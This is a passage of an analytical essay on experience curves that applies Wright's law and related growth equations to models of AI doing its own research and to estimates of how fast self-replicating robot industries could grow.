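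Lafond and colleagues reply that Mishina's result doesn't generalize to their other products. Across the 152 labor series, cumulative output still mattered after they controlled for monthly output. But their main regressions didn't include Mishina's alternative, the highest output so far, so they tested it less directly than his rejection of cumulative output.

Ilzetzki's results support part of Mishina's account in a much larger sample of 61 aircraft plants. To remove reverse causation, he measured demand for each plant's airplanes by all other plants' output of the same broad type. If the country needed more bombers, every bomber plant faced higher demand, however efficient it was. On average, each additional 1% of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent, after allowing for how intensively the plant used its equipment. The gains over the following year were 60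 to 100% larger in plants that had already been running close to capacity when the war began. Those plants were also more likely to adopt assembly-line methods, and they sent more work to subcontractors.

If capacity limits drive improvement, a doubling of experience brings more improvement when it comes from faster production than when it comes from many years at the same rate. Under Wright's law, both doublings have the same effect. In most historical data, the production rate has risen along with experience.

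### When experience suddenly grows faster

The share of progress due to time is h/(h + w·g), which shrinks when experience grows faster. An even split between experience and time is therefore not a fixed property of a technology. In the wartime labor data, experience grew by 20.1 a month and time accounted for a third of the progress. With the same h and w but the contract data's slower growth of 3.5 a month, time would have accounted for about three-quarters.

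Suppose an even split applied to solar modules at their historical growth rate. Their prices fell by 0.121 a year while experience grew by 0.318 a year. Half of that fall gives an autonomous trend of 0.0605, and the other half gives a true exponent of 0.19 instead of the fitted 0.38. The table shows how long the price would take to halve if experience grew at different rates and the autonomous trend stayed the same.

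| Growth of experience | Moore's law | Even split | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 5.7 years | 11.5 years | Never |
| Unchanged | 5.7 years | 5.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Doubles | 5.7 years | 3.8 years | 2.9 years |
| Rises tenfold | 5.7 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |

With an even split, only the half of progress that comes from experience speeds up. When experience grows twice as fast, progress is 1.5 times as fast, and when it grows ten times as fast, progress is 5.5 times as fast. At very high growth rates the autonomous trend hardly matters, and progress is nearly proportional to the growth of experience, but at half the rate that the fitted curve predicts. If time accounted for only a third of progress, as in the labor data, growing experience ten times as fast would make progress seven times as fast. If time accounted for 60%, as for unit costs, progress would be 4.6 times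 as fast.

The autonomous trend may not stay constant. If it comes from other industries, it won't speed up just because one product's output grows faster, but it could if those industries also grew faster.

The difference is easiest to see when many doublings happen at once. At its historical pace, solar experience doubles ten times in about 22 years, and the price falls to 7% of its starting level. An even split, which attributes half of the logarithmic fall to the doublings and half to the 22 years, gives the same 7%. If manufacturers completed the ten doublings in a single year, Wright's law would still predict 7%. An even split would predict about 25%, because the industry would not have had the other 21 years of outside progress.

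## 1985 to 2026: what the two laws predict for an AI that does its own research

In the industries covered so far, buyers largely determined how fast experience grew. A solar manufacturer can't complete ten doublings of output in a year unless people buy that many panels. But an AI system that does AI research could set its own pace. Its research improves the next system, which does more research per year, so experience grows faster. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the result of such a loop an intelligence explosion.

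Here, experience X is the cumulative research effort, and performance P is the research output per unit of hardware. Performance is the inverse of unit cost, so if P doubles, the same computers do twice as much research and each unit of research costs half as much.

### Doublings that take half as long

Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that the researchers responsible are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

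2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After four years, the computers have doubled in speed infinitely many times. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) presents the argument with these round numbers and credits it to Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning. Ord uses the term "singular growth" for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

The argument depends on an unusual reading of Moore's law. In the usual form, computers would keep doubling in speed every two years however fast the researchers ran. Solomonoff's argument instead counts years of the researchers' own working time. Let s be that time, and let P be 1 at the start. Researchers who run P times as fast as they did at first get P years of work done in each calendar year, so

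dP/ds = m·P and ds/dt = P, which gives dP/dt = m·P²

The solution is P = 1/(1 − mt), which becomes infinite at t = 1/m. For a doubling every two working years, m is 0.35, so P becomes infinite after 2.9 years. The series gives four years because it assumes the researchers speed up only at the end of each doubling.

Working time measures cumulative research effort, so the assumption amounts to P = e^(mX), where X is the total effort since the start. Each additional year of work raises performance by the same percentage, no matter how much research came before. Under Wright's law, the same percentage gain would require doubling the total research done so far.

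Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used slower figures and a somewhat different loop, in which a steady budget buys more and more artificial scientists. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x for the computing power a dollar buys. Both are 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

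In the second equation, a community of constant size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years, so A is 0.173. A community twice as large halves it every two years. For any positive budget, c becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years if the budget could buy the equivalent of the whole original community every year at starting prices, 11.11 years with a tenth of that budget, and 21.51 years with a hundredth. His arithmetic was slightly off, since the exact solutions are about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, but in both sets of figures, cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times as long.

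Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly enough to match the world's computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. Forty more years of falling costs would bring this down to $100 million, and from then on, spending $10 million a year would take the community's size to infinity in about 11 years. He took the infinity to mean that the equations break down, and he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

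### From Moravec to Yudkowsky

The roboticist Hans Moravec arrived at the same equation in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) and then tried to weaken it. He wrote V for computer speed and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and began with V = exp(W). If a fixed number of people add to W at a steady pace, V follows Moore's law. If computers add to W at a rate proportional to their speed, V becomes infinite at a finite date. People who keep working alongside the computers affect only the early part of the curve.

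Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". It assumes that every invention multiplies the benefit of all the others, as a faster sorting method multiplies the benefit of a faster chip, but new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Growth was still singular when he replaced exp(W) with the slower exp(√W). It was exponential with V = W and singular again with V = W². These last two are Wright's law with exponents of 1 and 2, because W is the running total of what the computers' research has produced.

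He couldn't solve the cases between them in 1999. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found a simple answer by writing the exponent as (n + 1)/n:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with the solution x = (n/(n − t))^n

The solution becomes infinite at t = n. This happens at t = 1 for an exponent of 2 and at t = 10 for an exponent of 1.1. An exponent of exactly 1 gives ordinary exponential growth. Any exponent above 1 makes the solution infinite in finite time, though that time may be far away.

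Hal Finney, a programmer whose message Hanson (1999) quotes in the mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec*, doubted that knowledge would keep growing in proportion to total computing power (dW/dt = V). He argued that returns diminish and that it gets harder to coordinate more and more computers and people. Moravec had mainly weakened the other link, from W to V, but diminishing returns in either link slow the loop.

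The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred V = W. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he noted that knowledge then grows exponentially if the amount of hardware is constant. If hardware also grows exponentially, knowledge grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its growth rate rises exponentially too. Kurzweil thought the history of computing since 1900 followed this pattern. He knew that any power above 1 leads to infinite knowledge, but he found that hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

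All of these models describe researchers who become faster, cheaper or more numerous. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that nobody had formally modeled smarter minds building still smarter ones. He quoted Anders Sandberg's 2010 survey, which also found "a notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion. Such models are still missing. Ord says that the recent economic models, which measure AI by its computational efficiency, describe a labor explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

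### The curve of capability

*The Curve of Capability*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong subtitled *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, argued against the idea of a "foom", forum slang for a sudden intelligence explosion. The author had added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer in the 1980s and 2,048 megabytes to a PC about two decades later. Each upgrade doubled the memory, and the benefit felt about the same. He proposed a general rule that each doubling of resources yields roughly the same gain in capability.

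His best evidence came from games. Chess programs gain roughly the same number of rating points each time their computing power doubles. The strongest Go programs of the 1990s gained nothing from faster processors because they relied on hand-written knowledge. With a new search method, Go programs later began to improve with each doubling in the same way as chess programs.

The human brain seems to contradict the rule. It only about tripled in size over five or six million years, yet humans went from a small niche to dominating the planet. The post argues that chimpanzees' brains were already powerful but lacked one ability, the use of symbols, so adding it had an enormous effect. It also argues that engineers have not neglected any comparable ability in computers, so there is none left to add.

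One of his examples undermines his conclusion. He wrote that each generation of computers takes twice as much computing power to design, in a given amount of time, as the one before. If each generation is also twice as fast, every generation takes equally long to design. Growth is then exponential, but only because the two factors are exactly equal, and a rule of thumb isn't precise enough to establish that. If each design took 1.9 times as much work as the last, each generation would take 95% as long as the one before, and infinitely many generations would fit into 20 times the length of the first. If each took 2.1 times as much work, every generation would take 5% longer than the last.

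A commenter pointed out that new algorithms can achieve far more than a doubling of computing power. When cryptographers published a 129-digit number as a factoring challenge, the classic estimate for factoring it by computer was about 10^15 years. New algorithms solved the problem within two decades. This is a good objection to a rule about hardware, but it doesn't show how much research the algorithms took, and the loop depends on that. Another commenter on *the curve of capability* doubted that self-improvement would run away but thought this hardly mattered, because a very clever mind running a million times faster than a human would be a huge jump in capability even if it never improved itself.

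### Wright's law with fixed hardware

Wright's law makes the argument precise. Let X and P both be 1 at the start, and let an AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Performance follows Wright's law, and the AI adds to experience in proportion to its performance:

P = X^w

dX/dt = k·P = k·X^w

The constant k is the growth rate of experience at the start. If k is 1 per year, the AI would at first need one year to do as much research as everyone had done before it. The solution depends on whether w is below, at or above 1:

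- For w below 1, X = [1 + (1 − w)·kt]^(1/(1−w)). Experience and performance grow as powers of time, which is slower than exponential.
- For w = 1, X = P = e^(kt), and growth is exponential.
- For w above 1, X = [1 − (w − 1)·kt]^(−1/(w−1)), which becomes infinite at t = 1/((w − 1)·k).

You can also see the threshold without solving anything. Performance doubles after 1/w doublings of experience, so each doubling of performance takes 2^(1/w) times as much research as the last, while the AI does research twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/w)/2. This factor is 1 when w is 1, as in the chip-design example.

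On fixed hardware, the loop can produce singular growth only if the cost of research falls by more than half with each doubling of cumulative research. The table uses k = 1 per year.

| Exponent, w | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | First doubling of performance | Second | Third | Performance after 1 year | Performance after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 23% | 3.4 years | 10.5 years | 32 years | 1.3 | 3.4 |
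| 0.85 | 45% | 0.87 years | 0.98 years | 1.11 years | 2.2 | 180 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 0.41 years | 0.33 years | 0.26 years | 8 | Infinite after 2 years |

With the solar exponent of 0.38, progress slows quickly, and each doubling of performance takes about three times as long as the last. With an exponent of 0.85, each doubling takes only 13% longer than the last, and performance still rises 180-fold in ten years. An exponent below the threshold therefore rules out acceleration on fixed hardware, but not very large gains. With an exponent of 1.5, performance rises eightfold in the first year and becomes infinite at the end of the second. This last case is Moravec's equation with n = 2.

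These results all assume that the power law still holds no matter how far experience grows beyond the measured range.

Manufacturing data suggest exponents below 1, but they are weak evidence about AI research, where the "product" is a better way of doing research. Even transistors, with a learning rate of 45%, had an exponent of about 0.86, which would fall to 0.43 if experience and time each accounted for half of the improvement.

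By Sahal's identity, w = m/g, a research field's exponent is above 1 whenever performance has grown faster than the cumulative research behind it. Suppose again that computers double in speed every two years, so m is 0.35. If cumulative research on chips had grown at 0.5 a year, the exponent would be 0.7. If it had grown at 0.2 a year, the exponent would be 1.75. Both histories produce the same Moore's law but have opposite implications for what happens when computers take over the research. As with any fitted exponent, an autonomous trend would make the estimate of w too high.

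### Wright's law with growing hardware

Companies also buy more computers. Suppose the stock of hardware grows exponentially at the rate b, whatever the AI achieves:

dX/dt = k·e^(bt)·X^w

For w below 1, the growth rate of experience settles at a constant g. The yearly amount of new research must then also grow at g. It grows at b because there is more hardware and at w·g because each unit of hardware does more, so g = b + w·g and

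g = b/(1 − w)

If hardware doubles every year, experience eventually doubles every 7.4 months with an exponent of 0.38 and every 1.8 months with an exponent of 0.85. Experience grows faster than the hardware, but still exponentially. With an exponent of 0.85 and an initial k of 1 per year, experience takes five years to reach about 90% of its final growth rate.

Growth is very sensitive to the exponent w when w is just below 1, because the multiplier 1/(1 − w) is 5 at w = 0.8, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Progress from outside the loop has the same effect as extra hardware, so an autonomous trend h changes the formula to g = (b + h)/(1 − w). At an exponent of exactly 1, the growth rate never levels off, and the result is Kurzweil's double exponential.

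So an AI with an exponent below 1 can sustain exponential growth only if something else keeps growing exponentially. If no new computers are added and there is no outside progress, the loop returns to the slower growth in the first two rows of the table. This analysis leaves out machines that also build more hardware for themselves, which would make b depend on the AI's progress.

### The same threshold in growth economics

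Economists studying AI usually start from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research improves technology. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labor and δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

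If λ is 1, the equation is Wright's law in another form. Moving all terms with A to the left gives A^(β−1)·dA = δ·L·dt. The sum of L over time is cumulative research effort, X, and with a suitable starting value for X, integrating both sides gives

A = (βδ·X)^(1/β)

Technology is thus a power of experience, with exponent w = 1/β. Jones's explanation of steady economic growth also parallels Sahal's identity. Technology can keep growing exponentially if the number of researchers grows exponentially, but not if that number stays constant.

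If AI systems do the research, labor is the amount of computing power, C, times the efficiency of the AI software, A. With L = C·A, the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With fixed computing power, growth is singular if 1 + λ − β > 1, or equivalently if λ/β > 1. This ratio is the returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Several research groups have tried to estimate r. When λ is 1, r equals the Wright exponent.

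Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which can be confused with the returns parameter. Both have a threshold of 1, but they can differ elsewhere. If λ is 1 and β is 2, the returns parameter is 0.5 and Ord's r is 0. If β is 0.5 instead, they are 2 and 1.5.

Duplicated work can decide the outcome. Suppose β is 0.8 and λ is 0.6. A team of constant size would improve technology as the 1.25th power of its cumulative effort, which appears to be above the threshold. But as an AI becomes more efficient, it adds researchers who work in parallel and partly duplicate each other's work. The returns parameter, λ/β, is only 0.75, so growth on fixed hardware is slower than exponential. Wright's law doesn't account for this duplication, because a thousand researchers working for one year count as the same experience as one researcher working for a thousand years.

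Solomonoff suspected the opposite for machines. In an afterthought to his essay, he argued that making a machine n times as large would raise its scientific productivity by much more than n. Human scientists can share only what they can put into words, whereas each part of a large machine has access to everything in the other parts. In Jones's equation, this would mean a λ above 1, which would make singular growth easier.

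### Between exponential and singular growth

With a power law, growth changes from exponential to singular as soon as the exponent passes 1. Ord shows that this sharp change comes from the choice of formula. Consider

dA/dt = A·log A

The growth rate, log A, keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. As A increases, successive doublings take times roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These get shorter without limit, but their sum has no limit either, so A never becomes infinite at any finite date. It grows doubly exponentially. With a power such as A^1.1, successive doubling times instead shrink by a constant factor, and their sum is finite. In general, if dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is

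t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

and growth is singular if f(A) is always positive and this integral is finite.

Moravec had found the doubly exponential case in 2003, and Kurzweil had argued that it was more plausible than any power above 1. It could arise if each researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from each other. Ord considers this possible but fragile, since a little duplicated work could push growth out of this narrow range. He thinks the main reason to expect growth of this kind is that each trip round the loop takes time.

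The equations so far assume that an AI benefits from each improvement immediately. In practice, developers have to design and train a new system or build a new chip before the gain can speed up further research. Ord calls the time for one full cycle of improvement the generation time. It ranges from seconds for rewriting the software around a model to months for better training and decades for a new way of making chips.

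If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, singular growth is impossible, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Suppose that the exponent is 1.5, as in the table, that a new system takes over every six months, and that each one works at a constant speed until its successor is ready. Performance is then 26 after two years, when the continuous model reaches infinity. Growth is still super-exponential, with performance reaching about 600 after three years and 260,000 after four.

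Ord's theorem covers the general case, in which generation times can change. Growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
- The gains per generation have an infinite sum, so that performance exceeds every limit.

Solomonoff's series meets the first condition, because 2 + 1 + ½ + … is 4. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also approach zero, but they don't meet it. If the first generation takes a year, the first thousand take 7.5 years, the first million take 14.4 years, and the total grows without limit. A large gain per generation can't compensate for this. In one of Ord's examples, each generation multiplies A by 2^A, but growth isn't singular because the generation times shrink only as 1/n. In another, the nth generation adds only 1/n to A, but growth is singular because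 the generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01, which is just fast enough to keep their total finite.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. The fastest loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself, change only a small part of what makes an AI better, so their gains would probably run out if nothing else improved. He therefore expects that an intelligence explosion would normally be super-exponential growth without a singularity. Growth would accelerate while AI takes over the work and generation times fall, continue at a fast exponential rate once generation times reach a minimum, and finally level off.

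Progress can still be fast with a minimum generation time. Suppose each generation raises performance by 20%, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, performance would become infinite after five years. With a minimum of one week, the generations stop getting shorter after about 4.8 years, when performance has risen almost 300-fold. From then on it rises about 13,000-fold a year, if the gains per generation continue. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

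His argument also limits what early data can show. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is super-exponential, but if the pattern continued, growth would never become singular. Returns measured over a limited range can't confirm or rule out singular growth unless we assume a formula, such as a power law, for returns outside that range. A measured exponent above 1 is therefore weaker evidence for singular growth than the equations suggest.

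### Percentages and points

The claim that each doubling brings the same gain can mean the same percentage, as in Wright's law, or the same number of points, as in chess, where a rating might rise from 2,000 to 2,100 to 2,200. *The Curve of Capability* uses examples of both kinds. When commenters asked which was meant, the answer was a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is a fixed percentage.

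The difference matters if research speed depends on the quantity in question. According to a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), designing machines plausibly has the same diminishing returns as chess. If intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows like T·log T over a time T, which is hardly faster than linear growth and would not be an explosion.

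But chess ratings are logarithms. In the Elo system, every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. If each doubling of computing power adds 100 points, it multiplies the odds by 1.78, so the odds follow a power law with an exponent of 0.83. If it adds 200 points, the exponent is 1.66. If a machine's research speed were proportional to these odds, growth would be singular on fixed hardware whenever each doubling added more than about 120 points. If research speed were proportional to the rating, growth would be barely faster than linear, whether each doubling added 100 points or 200. The chess results can't show which assumption is right, because they contain no information about how a higher rating would affect the speed of research.

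The scale is less arbitrary for Wright's law, because P is an amount of research per unit of hardware, and twice as much research has a definite meaning. Test scores have no such unit, so before using them in an equation like dX/dt = kP, we have to find out how much faster research goes when the score rises by a given amount.

Changing the scale used to describe a given course of events has a smaller effect. If A grows doubly exponentially, its logarithm grows only exponentially, so the same progress is super-exponential on only one of the two scales. But if A becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord therefore considers conclusions about whether growth is singular more robust than conclusions about whether it is super-exponential.

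It is robust to a change of scale only if both scales go to infinity together. If an AI makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its share of correct answers only reaches 100%. Ord warns that the time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, can become infinite in the same way as the time between mistakes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer tasks in the test, but it could still be worse than a human at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

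## 2025: experience curves for robots that build robots

An AI that does research on fixed hardware speeds itself up only if its Wright exponent is above 1. Robots that build robots add to their own hardware, which makes acceleration much easier. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought estimated how fast such robots could multiply. They called the paper a rough research note.

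They use "self-replicating robots" to mean a network of factories and machines that can together make all of its own parts. They assume that AI already does all the thinking as well as the best humans, and that it starts by directing human workers. They guess that this alone could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would be twice as productive, firms would be three times as well run, and office workers would move to manual jobs. Robots would then gradually replace the workers.

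### A first doubling in about a year

Their main estimate comes from American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (They print both figures in billions, but the estimate depends only on the ratio.) If factories made only more factories, they would take about two years to reproduce their own value. If the new factories also started building factories immediately, growth would compound and the doubling time would be 1.4 years.

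Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out human labor, which is roughly half the cost of making physical capital. But automated factories can run day and night, and good AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on a year or less. The estimate's weak point is that most factories make things like cars and shampoo, and a plant that produces a million dollars' worth of shampoo can't necessarily produce a million dollars' worth of machine tools.

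Their second estimate, which they trust less, is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, as well as the best workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. However, that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, since manufacturers spread the cost of a building over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, they would have to pay for new factories within the year, and building factories that fast is expensive. This raises the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with AI might halve the cost of a robot, which would bring the estimate back to about a year.

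For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Both estimates also assume that robots spend all their time making more robots. One of the authors acknowledged in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion* that today's economy reinvests only about 20% of its output, and that doublings would take five times as long at that rate.

### Any positive exponent is enough

If robots get cheaper to make as their number grows, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose that cost halves every three doublings and that the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years. Robots now cost half as much to make, so the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months:

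3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6

The total never passes six years, however many doublings it includes.

The same result follows from Wright's law. Let N be the number of robots, starting at 1, and suppose that none wear out, so that N also measures experience. The cost of a robot falls as N^(−w), so each robot can make k·N^w new ones per year, where k is the growth rate at the start. There are N robots at work, which gives

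dN/dt = N·k·N^w = k·N^(1+w)

with the solution N = (1 − wkt)^(−1/w). This becomes infinite at t = 1/(wk). For a first doubling time of about a year, k is 0.69, and an exponent of 1/3 puts the infinity at 4.3 years. The series gives six because it lets robots get cheaper only after every third doubling.

Robots that build robots increase in number as well as efficiency, while an AI on fixed hardware gains only efficiency. The growing number of robots would produce exponential growth even without learning, so in the model any learning makes growth singular, reaching infinity in finite time. The equation is the same as Moravec's from 2003, in which n is the number of doublings of experience needed to halve the cost.

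In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. The lower threshold is one good reason, but it doesn't make industry grow faster. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as they have trained it, whereas building millions of robots would take years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect industry's growth to start later than AI's and to be slower at first.

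They had no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so they collected figures from other sectors. The first two columns of the table contain those figures. The last two assume a first doubling time of one year and full reinvestment.

| Sector | Doublings that halve the cost | Measure of experience | Exponent, w | Years until N becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | Output | 0.1–1 | 1.4–14 |
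| Hardware | 1–2.5 | Output | 0.4–1 | 1.4–3.6 |
| Energy | 2–10 | Output | 0.1–0.5 | 2.9–14 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | Output | 0.2–0.5 | 2.9–7.2 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | Research | 0.1–0.5 | 2.9–14 |
| Whole economy | 3 | Research | 0.33 | 4.3 |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | Research | 5 | 0.3 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, no raw data) | 1 | Output | 1 | 1.4 |

From these figures, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. The corresponding times to infinity are 1.4 to 7.2 years. If robots reinvested only 20% of their output, the range would be 7 to 36 years.

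### Research effort is not output

The figure for Moore's law looks impossible, because if cost halved every 0.2 doublings of output, a single doubling would cut it by 97%. One commenter made this objection and thought that about two doublings per halving was more plausible for transistors.

The figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In an earlier working paper, they show how they calculated the 0.2. Chip density grew by 35% a year, while research productivity, the growth that a given number of researchers achieves, fell by 7% a year. In Jones's equation, research productivity falls β times as fast as technology grows, so β is 7/35, or 0.2, and the Wright exponent, 1/β, is 5.

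Sahal's identity gives the same answer. The industry had to increase its research effort by about 7% a year to keep density growing at a steady 35% a year, because each researcher achieved 7% less every year. With m = 0.35 and g = 0.07, w = m/g = 5.

When experience is measured by the number of transistors produced, the exponent from Lafond and colleagues' data is only about 0.86, or roughly 1.2 doublings of experience per halving of price. Experience grew by 0.58 a year, about eight times as fast as research effort. Because the exponent is the rate of improvement divided by the growth rate of experience, this difference alone would make it an eighth as large as the exponent for research effort. It is about a sixth as large because the price per transistor fell faster than density rose.

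So both exponents can be right, but only the one based on output belongs in the robot equation, unless research grows in step with the number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar assume in a footnote that it does. They call this roughly reasonable, because twice as many robots would provide twice as much opportunity to collect data and run experiments. In the transistor industry, however, research effort doubled only about once for every eight doublings of cumulative output.

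The figure of three doublings for the whole economy needs the same assumption. It comes from productivity growth of about 1.5% a year and a fall in research productivity of about 5%, so it also counts doublings of research effort. In general, if research grows as N^a, the exponent for robots is a·w. If research doubled only once for every two doublings of robots, three doublings per halving would become six, and the six years in the series would become twelve. The correction could also go the other way, because research could grow faster than the number of robots if AI systems were already doing vast amounts of research before the robots arrived.

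Allowing for duplicated work leaves the returns parameter, λ/β, at about 5, because λ and β shrink by about the same proportion. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations assuming that doubling the number of researchers raises effective research by only about 68% (λ = 0.75). Research productivity for chips then falls by 5.1% a year, so β drops to about 0.15.

The fitted exponents may still be too high for the reason Nordhaus gave. If half of the measured progress would have happened anyway, as in the wartime data, the true exponent is half as large. That again roughly doubles the time to infinity.

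### How fast robots could double

No real population of robots can become infinite, so Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how short the doubling time could get. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are probably too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions their population can double in about a day. Rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar propose days or weeks as the lower limit on the doubling time for robots.

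A commenter asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, since nobody would treat a cheetah's speed as an upper limit for machines. One author conceded that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Machines might beat the fruit fly, or they might be slower because a fruit fly can't build everything an economy needs.

The experience curve should also stop eventually, because the Earth can support only a limited number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar assume that energy is the limit. If robots ran on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each used 100 watts like a human body, there could be about 100 trillion of them. People have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so the number could grow a billionfold, or by about 30 doublings. With five doublings per halving of cost, the doubling time would fall from a year to about six days. With three, it would fall to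 about nine hours, and with one, to 0.03 seconds. Robots couldn't mine, smelt and assemble the materials for their copies in 0.03 seconds, so an exponent of 1 can't hold over such a range.

The starting doubling time of one year is also questionable, because it came mainly from data on all manufacturing capital, which is already enormous and can't grow a billionfold on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If industry as a whole can grow only that much, and uses as much energy per machine as today, halving the doubling time after every three doublings would shorten it from a year to between two and a half and five weeks. That is still extremely fast, but much slower than doubling in nine hours. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that their calculation leaves out factories and infrastructure, which could hold growth back if they get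 cheaper more slowly than robots.

Cheaper robots also don't necessarily need less energy to make. A commenter pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to produce the energy used to make it, and a wind turbine about half a year. If all of a panel's energy went into making more panels, a payback time of one year would allow a doubling every eight months. Doubling every week would require a payback time of ten days. Other commenters replied that physics doesn't require the payback to take a year. Duckweed, a small floating plant, collects sunlight and doubles in a few days. Much of the energy used to make a panel goes into its glass, and thinner designs could reduce that amount. The objection therefore applies to current panels, which the first doublings would probably have to rely on.

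Construction time is harder to get around. According to another commenter, a new mine takes 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction, after a decade or more of exploration. An author replied that an industry can still double every year if mines take three years to build, as long as it builds eight times as many in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This works for yearly doublings, but if industry doubled every month, it would grow almost 70-billion-fold before a three-year mine begun today could open. A minimum construction time therefore prevents singular growth, just as Ord's minimum generation time does.

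### Would a superintelligence have a steeper curve?

All of these exponents describe human engineers. A commenter on the post argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would need fewer doublings to halve the cost because it would learn more from each experiment. An author replied that if it learned ten times as much from every robot, it would get a one-time gain and then follow the old curve.

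In the formula, learning ten times as much per unit means replacing X with 10X:

C = B·(10X)^(−w) = 10^(−w)·B·X^(−w)

The author was right about this case because the factor 10^(−w) is a constant. With an exponent of 1/3, robots cost 54% less at every level of experience, but each doubling of experience still cuts the cost by 21%.

The curve could still look steeper for a while. If the superintelligence learned ten times as much from each new robot but nothing more from the old ones, the first doubling of cumulative production would add ten times as much experience as all the earlier robots had provided. Effective experience would grow elevenfold instead of twofold, and cost would fall by 55%. The next three doublings would cut cost by 29%, 24% and 22%, and the rate would soon settle at 21%.

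We can compare the two views in the robot equation. The table starts from a doubling time of one year and shows how much the number of robots must grow before the doubling time falls to one week.

| Assumption | Years until N becomes infinite | Growth in robots before weekly doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Human curve, three doublings per halving | 4.3 | 140,000-fold |
| Ten times as much learned per robot, same slope | 2.0 | 14,000-fold |
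| Slope twice as steep | 2.2 | 375-fold |

In the model, a tenfold gain in learning and a doubled slope bring the date of infinite growth forward by about the same amount, but with the steeper slope industry doesn't have to become as large first. If industry can grow no more than 1,000- to 10,000-fold before it runs out of energy, only the steeper slope leads to weekly doublings before that limit.

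The author's main argument against a permanently steeper slope was that the superintelligence's advantage would grow without limit, and the author saw no reason why it should. This unlimited growth follows from the formula. For example, with twice the exponent, a thousandfold increase in experience would reduce a superintelligence's costs by the same factor as a millionfold increase would reduce humans' costs.

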